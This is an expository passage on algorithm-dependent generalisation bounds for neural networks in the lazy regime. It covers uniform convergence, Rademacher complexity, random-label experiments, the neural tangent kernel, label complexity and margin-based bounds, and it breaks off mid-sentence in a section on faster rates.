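# Algorithm-dependent generalisation bounds for neural networks in the lazy regime, compared with uniform convergence

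## Generalisation bounds, uniform convergence and lazy training

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Classical learning theory obtains such bounds through uniform convergence, which proves one inequality for every model in a large set at once, so that it covers whichever model training produces. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections with adjustable numbers called weights. Modern networks often have many more weights than training examples, and a single architecture can represent an enormous set of functions, which makes it hard to get useful bounds from uniform convergence. Theorists have therefore looked for algorithm-dependent bounds, which also use facts about the training run. These bounds are easiest to prove in the lazy regime, where the weights of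 a very wide network barely move from their random starting values.

### Training loss, population loss and the gap

A training set S consists of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an input with its label, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the true label is y. Common choices are the squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)², and the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The training loss of a function f is its average over the training set,

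Rₙ(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and its population loss R(f) is the expected loss on a fresh pair from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference R(f) − Rₙ(f). Because the training set is random, a bound on the gap always comes with a probability: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, the gap is at most ε. For the 0–1 loss a bound of 1 or more is vacuous, since no error rate exceeds 1.

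The gap is easy to bound for a function f chosen without looking at the data, because the losses ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) are n independent draws with mean R(f). If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that their average differs from R(f) by at most √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.014, however complicated f is.

Training breaks the assumption because it uses S to choose f. Suppose we have twenty examples with coin-flip labels and 2²⁰ (about a million) classifiers that each guess at random. On average, one classifier gets all twenty training labels right, and a search for the lowest training error will find it. Its training error is zero, but its population error is one half, like that of every other classifier. In *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) locate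 the problem in this term, because the training loss of a function chosen to make that loss small is a biased estimate of its population loss, so the law of large numbers does not apply to it.

### Uniform convergence and Rademacher complexity

Uniform convergence repairs the argument by giving up on the particular function. Whatever f training selects from a set F, its gap cannot exceed the largest gap in the set:

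R(f) − Rₙ(f) ≤ sup over g in F of |R(g) − Rₙ(g)|.

The right-hand side no longer depends on how the algorithm made its choice. It does depend on the size of F, and the usual measure of that size is Rademacher complexity. Draw n random signs s₁, …, sₙ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ask how well the best function in F can line up with them on the training inputs:

Rad(F) = E sup over f in F of |(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ f(xᵢ)|.

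A set containing a single bounded function has complexity near zero, because a fixed function cannot adapt to random signs. A set of ±1-valued functions that can match every pattern of signs has the maximum complexity, 1.

For losses between 0 and 1, Bartlett and his co-authors state the link to the gap in both directions. Write Rad for the complexity of the set of loss functions (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y) with f in F. Then

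½ Rad − √(log 2/(2n)) ≤ E sup |R(f) − Rₙ(f)| ≤ 2 Rad,

and the largest gap on a given training set strays from its own average by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). Put together, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2 Rad + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The last term already appears in the bound for a single fixed function. The term 2 Rad accounts for choosing the function after seeing the data. The lower bound in the theorem matters as much as the upper bound for what follows, because when the Rademacher complexity is large, the worst gap in the set is also large, and no proof of uniform convergence over the same set can improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

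One example recurs in almost every bound for lazy networks. Let F be the linear functions f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, where φ(x) is a fixed vector of features of length at most B and the weight vector w has length at most r. The best w for a given set of signs points along the vector Σᵢ sᵢφ(xᵢ), so the supremum equals (r/n)·‖Σᵢ sᵢφ(xᵢ)‖. The cross terms in the squared length of that vector average to zero, because the signs are independent, which leaves an expected squared length of Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ)‖² ≤ nB². Hence

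Rad(F) ≤ rB/√n.

With r = 10, B = 1 and n = 10,000 this is 0.1. It does not depend on the number of features, so by this measure a linear model with a billion features and a short weight vector is simpler than one with a hundred features and a long weight vector. If the loss varies no faster than the prediction, moving from predictions to losses increases the measure by at most a constant factor. Support vector machines, a classical method of linear classification on fixed features, use the result directly by penalising the length of w during training.

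### Networks that fit random labels

The natural first choice for F is the set of all networks with a given architecture. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that choice by training standard image-classification networks on CIFAR10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every training label with a random class. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. Without regularisation (extra devices that favour simple models), a small version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels and 9.78% test accuracy, which is about chance level. When trained on the true labels, it reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy.

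| Network (no regularisation) | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers of 512 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, using random labels. It reached 95.20% training accuracy with no retuning. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor, and networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR10 labels, training error stayed at zero and test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew, so the networks were learning from the remaining signal while memorising the noise. The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with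 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n points in d dimensions, so memorisation does not require a very large network.

This makes bounds over a whole architecture almost useless. A bound that depends only on the architecture and on n takes the same value in both Inception runs. It must be at least 90 percentage points to be true of the run on random labels, which makes it useless for the run on true labels, where the gap was about 14 points. Rademacher complexity has the same problem. It measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random signs, much as the experiment tested fitting random classes, and a set that can fit any signs has complexity close to 1. The corresponding set of 0–1 losses has complexity about ½, so the upper bound 2 Rad is about 1, which is vacuous. By the lower half of the theorem, the worst gap in the set is at least about a quarter on average. Bounds based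 on counting weights are no better. For networks of the common ReLU type, the VC dimension (the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way) grows roughly as the number of weights times the depth, and the resulting bound grows as the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to n. With 1.65 million weights and CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, the square root is 5.7 even without the depth factor.

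Using the training algorithm in the bound does not solve the problem by itself, because the same algorithm produced both the memorising network and the useful one. Zhang and colleagues made this point about uniform stability, a strong form of algorithmic stability (how little the trained model changes when one training example is replaced). Uniform stability takes the worst case over all data sets, so its value is the same for true and random labels. A bound that distinguishes the two runs must depend on both the algorithm and the data.

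### Three kinds of statement

Much confusion about generalisation bounds for neural networks comes from not stating which functions a bound covers. The table defines three terms used throughout the later sections.

| Kind of statement | With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the gap is at most ε for | What the proof draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture-wide | every network of the architecture | depth, number of weights, any size limits imposed on the weights |
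| Reachable-set | every network that the algorithm can end at, or pass through, on typical training data | the complexity of that smaller set, and a proof that training stays inside it |
| Trained-network | the one network that training produced from S | the training run itself, for instance its stability or an exact formula for its result |

An architecture-wide bound implies a reachable-set bound with the same ε, and a reachable-set bound implies a trained-network bound, except for the small probability that training leaves the set. Neither converse holds. The reachable set includes networks trained on other samples from the same distribution, and a reachable-set bound must also control their loss on S, even though the algorithm would never produce them from S.

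"Algorithm-dependent" bounds may concern either the set of networks that training can reach or the trained network itself, so they may still use uniform convergence. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) described the many algorithm-dependent bounds that followed the random-label experiments as still based on uniform convergence, applied to a smaller set of hypotheses. They also took this shrinking to its limit by formally defining the tightest uniform-convergence bound, which a later section covers along with their counterexamples.

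The reachable set must be fixed before seeing S. Otherwise it could consist of only the network trained on S, and "uniform" convergence over it would add nothing to the trained-network statement. The set also depends on the data distribution. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, an updated republication of their paper, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) call the size of the subset of models that the learning procedure can achieve its "effective capacity". Their experiments show that this capacity is large enough to memorise the training set if random labels count among the possible data. The reachable set can be small only if "typical training data" means data with a learnable pattern.

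Bounding the complexity of a reachable set requires a description of where training goes. Nobody has a usable description for ordinary deep networks, but there is a short one for very wide networks with a suitable scaling.

### Why wide networks train lazily

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣᵀx), with r running from 1 to m.

Here x is a d-dimensional input of length 1, σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the ReLU activation, each wᵣ is a weight vector whose d entries start as independent standard normal numbers, and each aᵣ is +1 or −1, chosen at random and then held fixed. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) analysed this network, with a variable scale for the initial weights, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. A sum of m terms with random signs is of order √m, so the factor 1/√m keeps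 the initial output at order 1.

The gradient of the output with respect to one neuron's weights is (aᵣ/√m)·x if the neuron is active on x, meaning wᵣᵀx ≥ 0, and zero otherwise. For the squared loss summed over the training set, a step of gradient descent with step size η changes neuron r by

−η (aᵣ/√m) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where the sum runs over the training inputs on which the neuron is active. So each step moves each neuron by an amount proportional to 1/√m. The output, though, responds to all the neurons at once. A neuron's displacement carries the factor aᵣ/√m, and its effect on the output carries the same factor again. The product is aᵣ²/m = 1/m, always positive, so the m small effects add up instead of cancelling and the total is of order 1. The speed at which the outputs approach the labels therefore does not depend on m, nor does the number of steps that training needs. After all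 those steps each neuron has still moved by only about 1/√m.

This small movement leaves the gradients nearly unchanged. For a ReLU neuron, the gradient at x changes only if the neuron switches between active and inactive on x. At initialisation wᵣᵀx is a standard normal variable, so only a fraction of about 1/√m of the neurons have wᵣᵀx close enough to zero for a movement of order 1/√m to switch them. For a smooth activation, each slope σ′(wᵣᵀx) shifts by order 1/√m, with the same result.

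For example, suppose that m = 10,000, so that 1/√m = 0.01, and that training has to raise the output at a single input x by 1. About 5,000 neurons are active on x. If each moves by 0.02 in the direction aᵣx, each adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the output, and together they add 1. For inputs with 784 coordinates, as in MNIST images, a neuron's weight vector starts with a length of about 28, so it moves by less than a thousandth of its length. About 1.6% of the neurons, some 160, start within 0.02 of the switching point. Even if all of them switched, they would change the output by at most 160 × 0.0002 = 0.032, about 3% of the change that training made. A network with m = 100 would need movements of 0.2, and about 16% of its neurons would start within 0.2 of the switching point.

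The argument looks circular, since the gradients stay nearly fixed only if the weights hardly move, and the weights hardly move only if the loss falls quickly along nearly fixed gradients. Proofs avoid the circularity by assuming a condition at the start of training. For smooth models, Bartlett and colleagues assume that the rate at which the gradients change as the weights move, multiplied by the initial error on the training set, is less than a quarter of the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the gradients at the n training inputs. The training loss then falls exponentially to zero, and the weights stay within a fixed neighbourhood of their starting point.

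The required width grows with n because many examples move a neuron in many directions. For Gaussian inputs and a smooth activation, Bartlett and colleagues show that the root-mean-square movement of a neuron that starts with length 1 is at most a constant times √(n/(md)). They guarantee convergence when md is large compared with n², and guarantee that the network matches its linear approximation on new data when m is large compared with n⁵/d⁴. For n = 10,000 and d = 784, ignoring constants, these conditions correspond to widths of about 130,000 and 260 million. Bartlett and colleagues do not expect the second condition to be tight. Both widths are much larger than the m = 10,000 in the heuristic calculation, and bounds proved through lazy training require the theorems' widths.

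Experiments on small problems give results closer to the heuristic. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 2¹⁷ steps, varying the width m. The relative change in the input and output weights shrank as 1/√m, and that in the intermediate weights as 1/m. The change in the matrix of gradient inner products was at most of order 1/√m and usually closer to 1/m. Training on only 128 examples is an easy test of laziness, because the required width grows with the number of examples.

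### The linearised model and the neural tangent kernel

Since the gradients hardly change, a first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights θ₀ can replace the network:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩.

This linearised model is linear in the weights θ but is still a complicated function of x, because the feature vector φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀) depends on x through the activations of the whole network. Training is lazy when the network stays close to this model throughout.

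The inner product of two such feature vectors is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩.

It measures how far a gradient step on one input moves the output at another. For the two-layer ReLU network it equals xᵀx′ times the fraction of neurons active on both inputs. As m grows, that fraction settles at a fixed value, and for unit-length inputs the kernel becomes

K(x, x′) = xᵀx′ (π − arccos(xᵀx′))/(2π).

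The kernel value is ½ for identical inputs, 1/6 for inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, and 0 for perpendicular inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved the general result for fully connected networks of any depth. As the layers become infinitely wide, the NTK at initialisation converges to a limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, and it then stays constant during training. They checked this numerically with a network of depth 4, using ten random initialisations and 200 steps of gradient descent. The kernel visibly grew during training at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000.

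With a fixed kernel and the squared loss, one can solve the training run exactly. Let H be the n × n matrix of NTK values between training inputs, y the vector of labels and u(t) the vector of outputs on the training inputs at time t. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

u(t) − y = e^(−ηHt) (u(0) − y).

The error along each eigenvector of H decays at its own rate, fastest for the largest eigenvalues. If all eigenvalues are positive, the error goes to zero whatever the labels are, and so a lazy network fits random labels as well. At a new input x, the prediction at the end of training is

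f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ (y − u(0)),

where f₀ is the network's output before training and k(x) lists the NTK values between x and the n training inputs. If the initial output is zero, this is k(x)ᵀH⁻¹y, the formula for kernel regression without regularisation: a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that reflect similarity to x. A simple trick makes the initial output zero. One duplicates every neuron and gives the copy the opposite sign aᵣ, so that the two halves cancel at the start. Without the trick, the random initial function adds noise to the predictions away from the training points, and Jacot and colleagues show that in the infinite-width limit this noise is Gaussian with mean zero. The exact formula needs the squared loss. With other losses the linearised model still describes lazy training, as Lee and colleagues stress, but there is in general no closed-form solution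 to write down.

Many weight vectors fit the training labels in the linearised model, and gradient descent converges to the one closest to θ₀. Its squared distance from θ₀ is (y − u(0))ᵀH⁻¹(y − u(0)), which depends on the labels. If the weights stay within distance r of θ₀, the linearised network belongs to a set of linear functions with feature vectors ∇f(x; θ₀). By the norm-ball calculation, the Rademacher complexity of this set is at most rB/√n, where B is the largest gradient length. For the two-layer network at large width, B is √½, about 0.71, so adding neurons does not increase the bound as long as r does not grow. The initial function f₀, fixed before the data arrive, adds at most a term of order 1/√n.

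Small-norm predictors can fit every label and still do well with kernels other than the NTK. Zhang and colleagues solved unregularised kernel regression with a standard Gaussian kernel and obtained 1.2% test error on MNIST. When they applied a wavelet transform to the images first, the test error fell to 0.6%, even though the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. A norm is informative relative to one set of features, and comparing norms across different kernels can be misleading.

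### Making almost any model lazy

The derivation so far suggests that laziness comes from width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that it comes from scale, and that width produces it only through the factor 1/√m. Their criterion compares two relative changes in one small gradient step, that of the loss and that of the model's derivative. Training is lazy when the loss falls substantially while the derivative hardly moves. For the squared loss with targets y and a model h with starting weights w₀, this holds when

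κ = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1, where Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Now multiply the output by a constant α. The second derivative in the numerator grows by α and the squared first derivative in the denominator by α², so κ shrinks as 1/α as long as the initial output αh(w₀) does not grow. The simplest way to ensure that is to start from h(w₀) = 0.

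Scaling up a model's output can make it train lazily even if it has only one weight. Let h(w) = w² − 1, and train αh to output 1, starting from w = 1, where h is 0 and its slope is 2. With α = 1, the weight has to reach √2 ≈ 1.414, while the linear approximation predicts 1.5, and the slope of h grows by 41%. With α = 100, the weight has to reach 1.00499, the linear approximation predicts 1.005, and the slope grows by only 0.5%.

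Chizat and colleagues prove the general statement for smooth models with zero initial output. They divide the loss by α² to keep the training speed comparable across α. Over any fixed training time, the model's weights then move by order 1/α. The model and its linearisation stay within order 1/α² of each other in their weights and order 1/α in their outputs. The constants can grow exponentially with the training time in general, but for the squared loss the bound on the difference grows only with the square of the number of steps. If the loss is strongly convex and the model has enough weights to fit any set of outputs near its starting point, the outputs stay close for all time. Bartlett and colleagues reach a matching conclusion for two-layer networks with the duplicated-neuron start. When α is large, the total number of weights md need only be large compared with n·log n, far below the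 n² required when α is of order 1.

The scaling factor need not be explicit. In a network with q layers of weights, ReLU activations and no bias terms, multiplying all initial weights by λ multiplies the output by λ^q, so a large initialisation makes the network lazy, provided that its initial output stays bounded. For two-layer networks with output factor c(m) in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues find that the expected κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·c(m)). With c(m) = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network widens. With c(m) = 1/m, the second term stays at order 1, and width no longer forces laziness. Each of the m neurons then has an effect of order 1/m on the output, so the neurons have to move by order 1 to change the output by order 1. In this mean-field scaling the kernel changes during training, which is the beginning of feature learning. Two equally wide networks can therefore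 differ in whether they train lazily, and experiments are needed to tell whether the lazy one is as accurate.

When training is lazy and the initial output is zero, the norm-ball bound does not depend on α. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the norm of every gradient vector by α and divides the distance the weights move by α, so the product rB is unchanged. A small weight movement is therefore evidence of a small generalisation gap only if its product with the gradient norm is also small.

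## Proofs that bound how far the weights move

Most proofs of algorithm-dependent bounds for lazy networks have an optimisation step and a statistical step. The optimisation step shows that gradient descent, started from random weights W(0), reaches a small training loss without leaving a ball of some radius r around W(0). The statistical step applies uniform convergence to all the networks in that ball, which bounds the generalisation gap by a quantity that depends on r and the sample size n but hardly on the width m. The trained network lies in the ball, so its population loss is also small. This reachable-set bound is more useful when r is small and the optimisation step doesn't require a very wide network.

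### The distance that training covers

Arora and colleagues carried out both steps for the two-layer ReLU network of the previous section, training its first layer by gradient descent on the squared loss. Their analysis uses the matrix H of limiting NTK values between the training inputs, with eigenvalues λᵢ, matching unit eigenvectors vᵢ and smallest eigenvalue λ₀. If the initial outputs are close to zero, the distance between the labels and the network's outputs after k steps is, up to a small error,

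‖y − u(k)‖ = √( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2k) (vᵢᵀy)² ).

This is the decay along eigenvectors from the previous section, in discrete steps. The error decays quickly when the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, so much of their error decays slowly. Arora and colleagues use this to explain why networks take longer to fit random labels.

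The same calculation gives the distance that the weights travel. Let Z be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the output at the n training inputs, taken at W(0). At large width ZᵀZ is nearly equal to H. Step k of the linearised model changes the weights by ηZ(I − ηH)^k y, and the matrices η(I − ηH)^k add up to H⁻¹ over all k, so the total change is

W(∞) − W(0) = Z H⁻¹ y.

Its squared length is yᵀH⁻¹(ZᵀZ)H⁻¹y = yᵀH⁻¹y. This number is the label complexity, and its square root is the radius of the ball.

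For example, if two training inputs x₁ and x₂ are unit vectors with inner product ½ (60 degrees apart), then H has ½ on the diagonal and 1/6 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2/3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1/3. The complexity is 2/(2/3) = 3 for the labels (1, 1) and 2/(1/3) = 6 for (1, −1). With step size 1, each step cuts the error to a third for equal labels but only to two thirds for opposite labels. Because the gradients at x₁ and x₂ overlap, a step that raises the output at one input also raises it at the other. With opposite labels, the updates for the two inputs therefore partly cancel, and the weights travel √6 ≈ 2.45 instead of √3 ≈ 1.73.

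These formulas hold exactly only for the linearised model. For the real network, Arora and colleagues start from an earlier theorem by Du and others, which shows that each step multiplies the training loss by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2. One step moves a single neuron by at most η√(n/m)·‖y − u(k)‖. Because the error shrinks at each step, these moves add up to at most a constant times n/(λ₀√m). Few neurons therefore switch, and the NTK matrix stays close to its initial value. The total movement of all the weights is then at most √(yᵀH⁻¹y) plus terms that are negligible when the network is wide and its initial weights are small.

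### Uniform convergence over the ball

The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity of the set of networks whose weights lie within total distance r of W(0) and in which no neuron has moved further than a limit of order 1/√m. The limit on each neuron keeps the network almost linear in its weights, because most neurons start further than this limit from their switching point on xᵢ and so behave linearly on xᵢ throughout the set. The norm-ball calculation of the previous section then applies, with gradients of length √½, and gives a Rademacher complexity of r/√(2n). The few neurons that can switch add terms that vanish as m grows. With r = √(yᵀH⁻¹y), doubling the Rademacher complexity gives the main term of the bound, √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n).

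The radius depends on the training labels, but uniform convergence needs a set chosen before the data arrive. Arora and colleagues handle this in the standard way, by proving uniform convergence for the balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on together, and then using the smallest ball that contains the trained network. The balls' centre, W(0), is the random initialisation, which does not depend on the data. Only about √(n/λ₀) different radii can occur, so covering them all adds at most a logarithmic term to the bound.

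The finished theorem concerns any loss with values between 0 and 1 that equals zero when the prediction matches the label and changes no faster than the prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, after enough steps of gradient descent, the population loss of the trained network is at most

√(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) + O(√(log(n/(λ₀δ))/n)).

For labels ±1 the same expression bounds the error rate. The width m does not appear in it, and anyone can compute the main term from the training set without training a network.

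### Labels with low and high complexity

The bound is informative when the label complexity grows more slowly than n. Arora and colleagues prove that if the labels follow a linear target, yᵢ = βᵀxᵢ with β of length 1, then √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3 for every n. The complexity is then at most 9, so with n = 1,800 examples the main term is at most √(18/1,800) = 0.1. The standard Rademacher theorem in their proof adds 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.096 for δ = 0.05, nearly as large as the main term.

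The number of examples n does not matter here because the same displacement of the weights fits the labels for any n. Suppose every neuron moves by 2aᵣβ/√m. About half the neurons are active on any input x, and each active neuron adds (aᵣ/√m)·(2aᵣ/√m)·βᵀx = (2/m)βᵀx to the output, so the total change is βᵀx. The displacement has length 2 over all the neurons. Gradient descent finds the shortest displacement that fits the labels, so the complexity is in fact at most 2² = 4, and 800 examples would be enough.

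The theorem also covers even powers of a linear function. For a target (βᵀx)^p with p even and β of length 1, √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3p, so 7,200 examples are enough to bring the main term to 0.1 for a quadratic target. For a sum of targets, √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most the sum of the individual values, so sums of such functions are learnable too. The theorem does not cover odd powers above the first, because they are missing from the kernel's power series in t = xᵀx′, which is t/4 + t²/(2π) + t⁴/(12π) + …. In two or more dimensions, no finite movement of the first-layer weights in this network represents (βᵀx)³ on the whole sphere, and yᵀH⁻¹y for a cubic target grows without limit as the sample fills the sphere.

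Random labels are at the other extreme. If the yᵢ are independent random signs, the cross terms in yᵀH⁻¹y average to zero, and the average complexity is the trace of H⁻¹, the sum of the reciprocals 1/λᵢ. Every diagonal entry of H is ½, so the eigenvalues add up to n/2. Among positive numbers with a given sum, the sum of reciprocals is smallest when all the numbers are equal. Here that means λᵢ = ½ for every i, so

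E[yᵀH⁻¹y] = trace(H⁻¹) ≥ 2n.

A complexity of 2n puts the main term at 2, which is vacuous for a loss that never exceeds 1. The bound is also vacuous in at least three quarters of all draws. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the complexity is at least n²/(yᵀHy). Since yᵀHy averages n/2, Markov's inequality implies that yᵀHy exceeds 2n in at most a quarter of draws. In the rest, the complexity is at least n/2 and the main term is at least 1. Unlike architecture-wide bounds, this bound can therefore be small for learnable labels while being vacuous for random ones. On two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR, Arora and colleagues found that the complexity measure rises with the share of random labels.

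The same calculation shows that the bound is weak even when only some of the labels are wrong. If each ±1 label flips independently with probability p, the flips add independent noise of variance 4p(1 − p) to each label, which adds at least 8p(1 − p)n to the average complexity. For p = 0.1 that is 0.72n, which gives a main term of 1.2 whatever the sample size. The main term reaches 1 at about 6.7% flipped labels. Above that level the bound is typically vacuous even if the trained network still predicts well, because the weights must move far to interpolate the noise and the bound grows with the distance they move.

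### The required width and the smallest eigenvalue

The theorem assumes that the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive, which holds whenever no two training inputs are parallel. It also assumes that the initial weights have a standard deviation of order at most λ₀/n and that the network is very wide. The convergence theorem used in the optimisation step already requires a width m of order n⁶/λ₀⁴. For n = 10,000, the factor n⁶ alone is 10²⁴, while the networks in Arora and colleagues' experiments had 10,000 neurons.

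The eigenvalue assumption is the more delicate one, because λ₀ depends on n. *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Su and Yang, 2019) proves that for any data distribution in a fixed dimension, the smallest eigenvalue of H/n tends to zero as n grows. This follows from the trace alone, because the average eigenvalue of H/n is 1/(2n) and the smallest cannot exceed the average. The largest eigenvalue of H/n converges to a positive constant, and the step size must stay below its reciprocal, so the guaranteed speed of training also tends to zero.

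The undivided λ₀, on which the width depends, also shrinks in a fixed dimension, because the closest pair of points gets closer as more points are added to the sphere. Two unit inputs at a small angle θ have nearly equal gradients, so λ₀ is at most about θ/(2π). An angle of 0.01 radians gives λ₀ ≤ 0.0016, and the factor 1/λ₀⁴ in the width then exceeds 10¹¹. If that pair has opposite labels, those two examples alone have a label complexity of more than 1,200.

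A small λ₀ does not directly worsen the main term, since a linear target has complexity at most 4 however small λ₀ becomes. But it increases the width and number of steps the theorem requires, which weakens the claim that the theorem describes networks anyone could train. Su and Yang also point out that without assumptions on the target function the generalisation bound may fail to decrease with n, as the random-label calculation confirms. To address the training problem, they follow only the components of the target along the large eigenvalues. If the target lies in finitely many eigenspaces of the limiting kernel operator, a width of order n·log n suffices for the training error to fall to order 1/√n at a speed that does not depend on n.

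The objection is also weaker in high dimensions. *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training* (2023) proves that λ₀ stays above a constant when n is much smaller than d. Standard image data sets don't meet this condition (CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each). Other proofs don't use the eigenvalue. For regression with deep ReLU networks, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the usual assumptions on H by comparing the network with kernel regression. Proofs for classification usually use a margin instead.

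### The NTK margin

A classifier only has to get the sign of each label right, and fitting ±1 exactly is more than the task demands. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, replaced the condition on λ₀ with a condition on separability. Assign to every possible starting weight z a direction v(z) of length at most 1. The data have NTK margin γ > 0 if some such assignment satisfies

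y · E[ ⟨v(z), x⟩ · 1(zᵀx > 0) ] ≥ γ

for almost every pair (x, y) from the distribution, where z is a standard Gaussian vector and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In a finite network, neuron r receives the displacement aᵣv(wᵣ)/√m. The whole displacement has length at most 1, and in the linearised model it gives every training input an output of the correct sign and of size at least γ, minus an error of order √(log(n)/m).

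Margin and label complexity are closely related. The weights that fit ±1 labels exactly have moved by √(yᵀH⁻¹y), so after rescaling to unit length they separate the classes by 1/√(yᵀH⁻¹y), and the largest possible margin on the training set is at least that. In the example with two inputs, it is 0.58 for equal labels and 0.41 for opposite ones. The largest margin can be much larger than this lower bound because it depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. The cap on the length of each v(z) makes the condition of Ji and Telgarsky somewhat stricter, but at worst it replaces the largest margin by its square.

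Their paper works out the margin in several cases. If a linear classifier separates the inputs themselves with margin γ₀, giving every neuron the same direction yields γ = γ₀/2. On any finite training set without parallel inputs, the margin is positive for every labelling, though possibly tiny. With random labels, it falls to order 1/√n. In the noisy 2-XOR distribution, the first two coordinates of x are proportional to (±1, 0) for one class and (0, ±1) for the other, and the remaining coordinates are random signs. No linear classifier separates the classes, because x and −x always belong to the same class, but the NTK margin is at least 1/(60d).

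Ji and Telgarsky train with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which approaches zero as the output grows in the correct direction. The optimisation step uses a reference point W̄ = W(0) + sU, where U is the separating displacement and s is a scale of order log(1/ε)/γ, plus a logarithmic term in n. At W̄ every training example already has a large correct output, so its loss is below ε/4. A short calculation with the convexity of the loss then gives, for any step size η ≤ 1,

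η Σ (training losses so far) + ‖W(t) − W̄‖² ≤ ‖W(0) − W̄‖² + 2η Σ (losses of W̄ so far),

where the losses of W̄ are those it has with the gradients of the current network. The right-hand side stays small because W̄ is close to W(0) and has a small loss. One inequality thus controls the training loss and the distance from the reference point together, and the smallest eigenvalue of H never enters.

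To state their gradient-descent theorem, write A = √(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε). If the width is at least 65,536·A²/γ⁸, gradient descent runs for 32A²/(γ²ηε) steps, and one keeps the network from the step with the smallest training loss, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ its error rate on new data is at most

2ε + 16A/(γ²√n) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The middle term comes from the Rademacher complexity of the set of networks in which no neuron has moved further than 16A/(γ²√m). The required width grows only with the logarithms of n, 1/ε and 1/δ, whereas earlier theorems needed a width polynomial in at least one of them. For random labels, γ is at most of order 1/√n, so the middle term grows with n and the bound is vacuous.

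The improvement is in the rates of growth, and the constants are still very large. With γ = 0.1, ε = δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, A is about 9.6, the required width is about 6 × 10¹⁴, and the middle term is about 154. The middle term falls to 0.1 only at around 37 billion examples. Some dependence of the width on γ is unavoidable in this kind of proof. For the 2-XOR data in at least 20 dimensions, Ji and Telgarsky show that if m is at most √(d − 2)/4, then with probability ½ no displacement lets the initial gradients separate four suitably chosen points. The width must therefore grow at least as fast as 1/√γ, which is far slower than the theorem's 1/γ⁸. They note that a narrower network may still solve the problem, but only by leaving the lazy regime.

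### From 1/√n to 1/n

The bounds so far shrink as 1/√n, the rate of Hoeffding's inequality. A faster rate is possible when the training loss is small, because the loss then varies less by chance. For example, a fixed classifier with true error rate p makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn). If it makes none, p is therefore at most 3/n with 95% confidence. For n = 10,000 this bound is 0.0003, compared with 0.014 from Hoeffding's inequality.

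Uniform convergence can use the same effect. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari proved in 2010 that for smooth non-negative losses, with constants and logarithms left out, every f in a set satisfies

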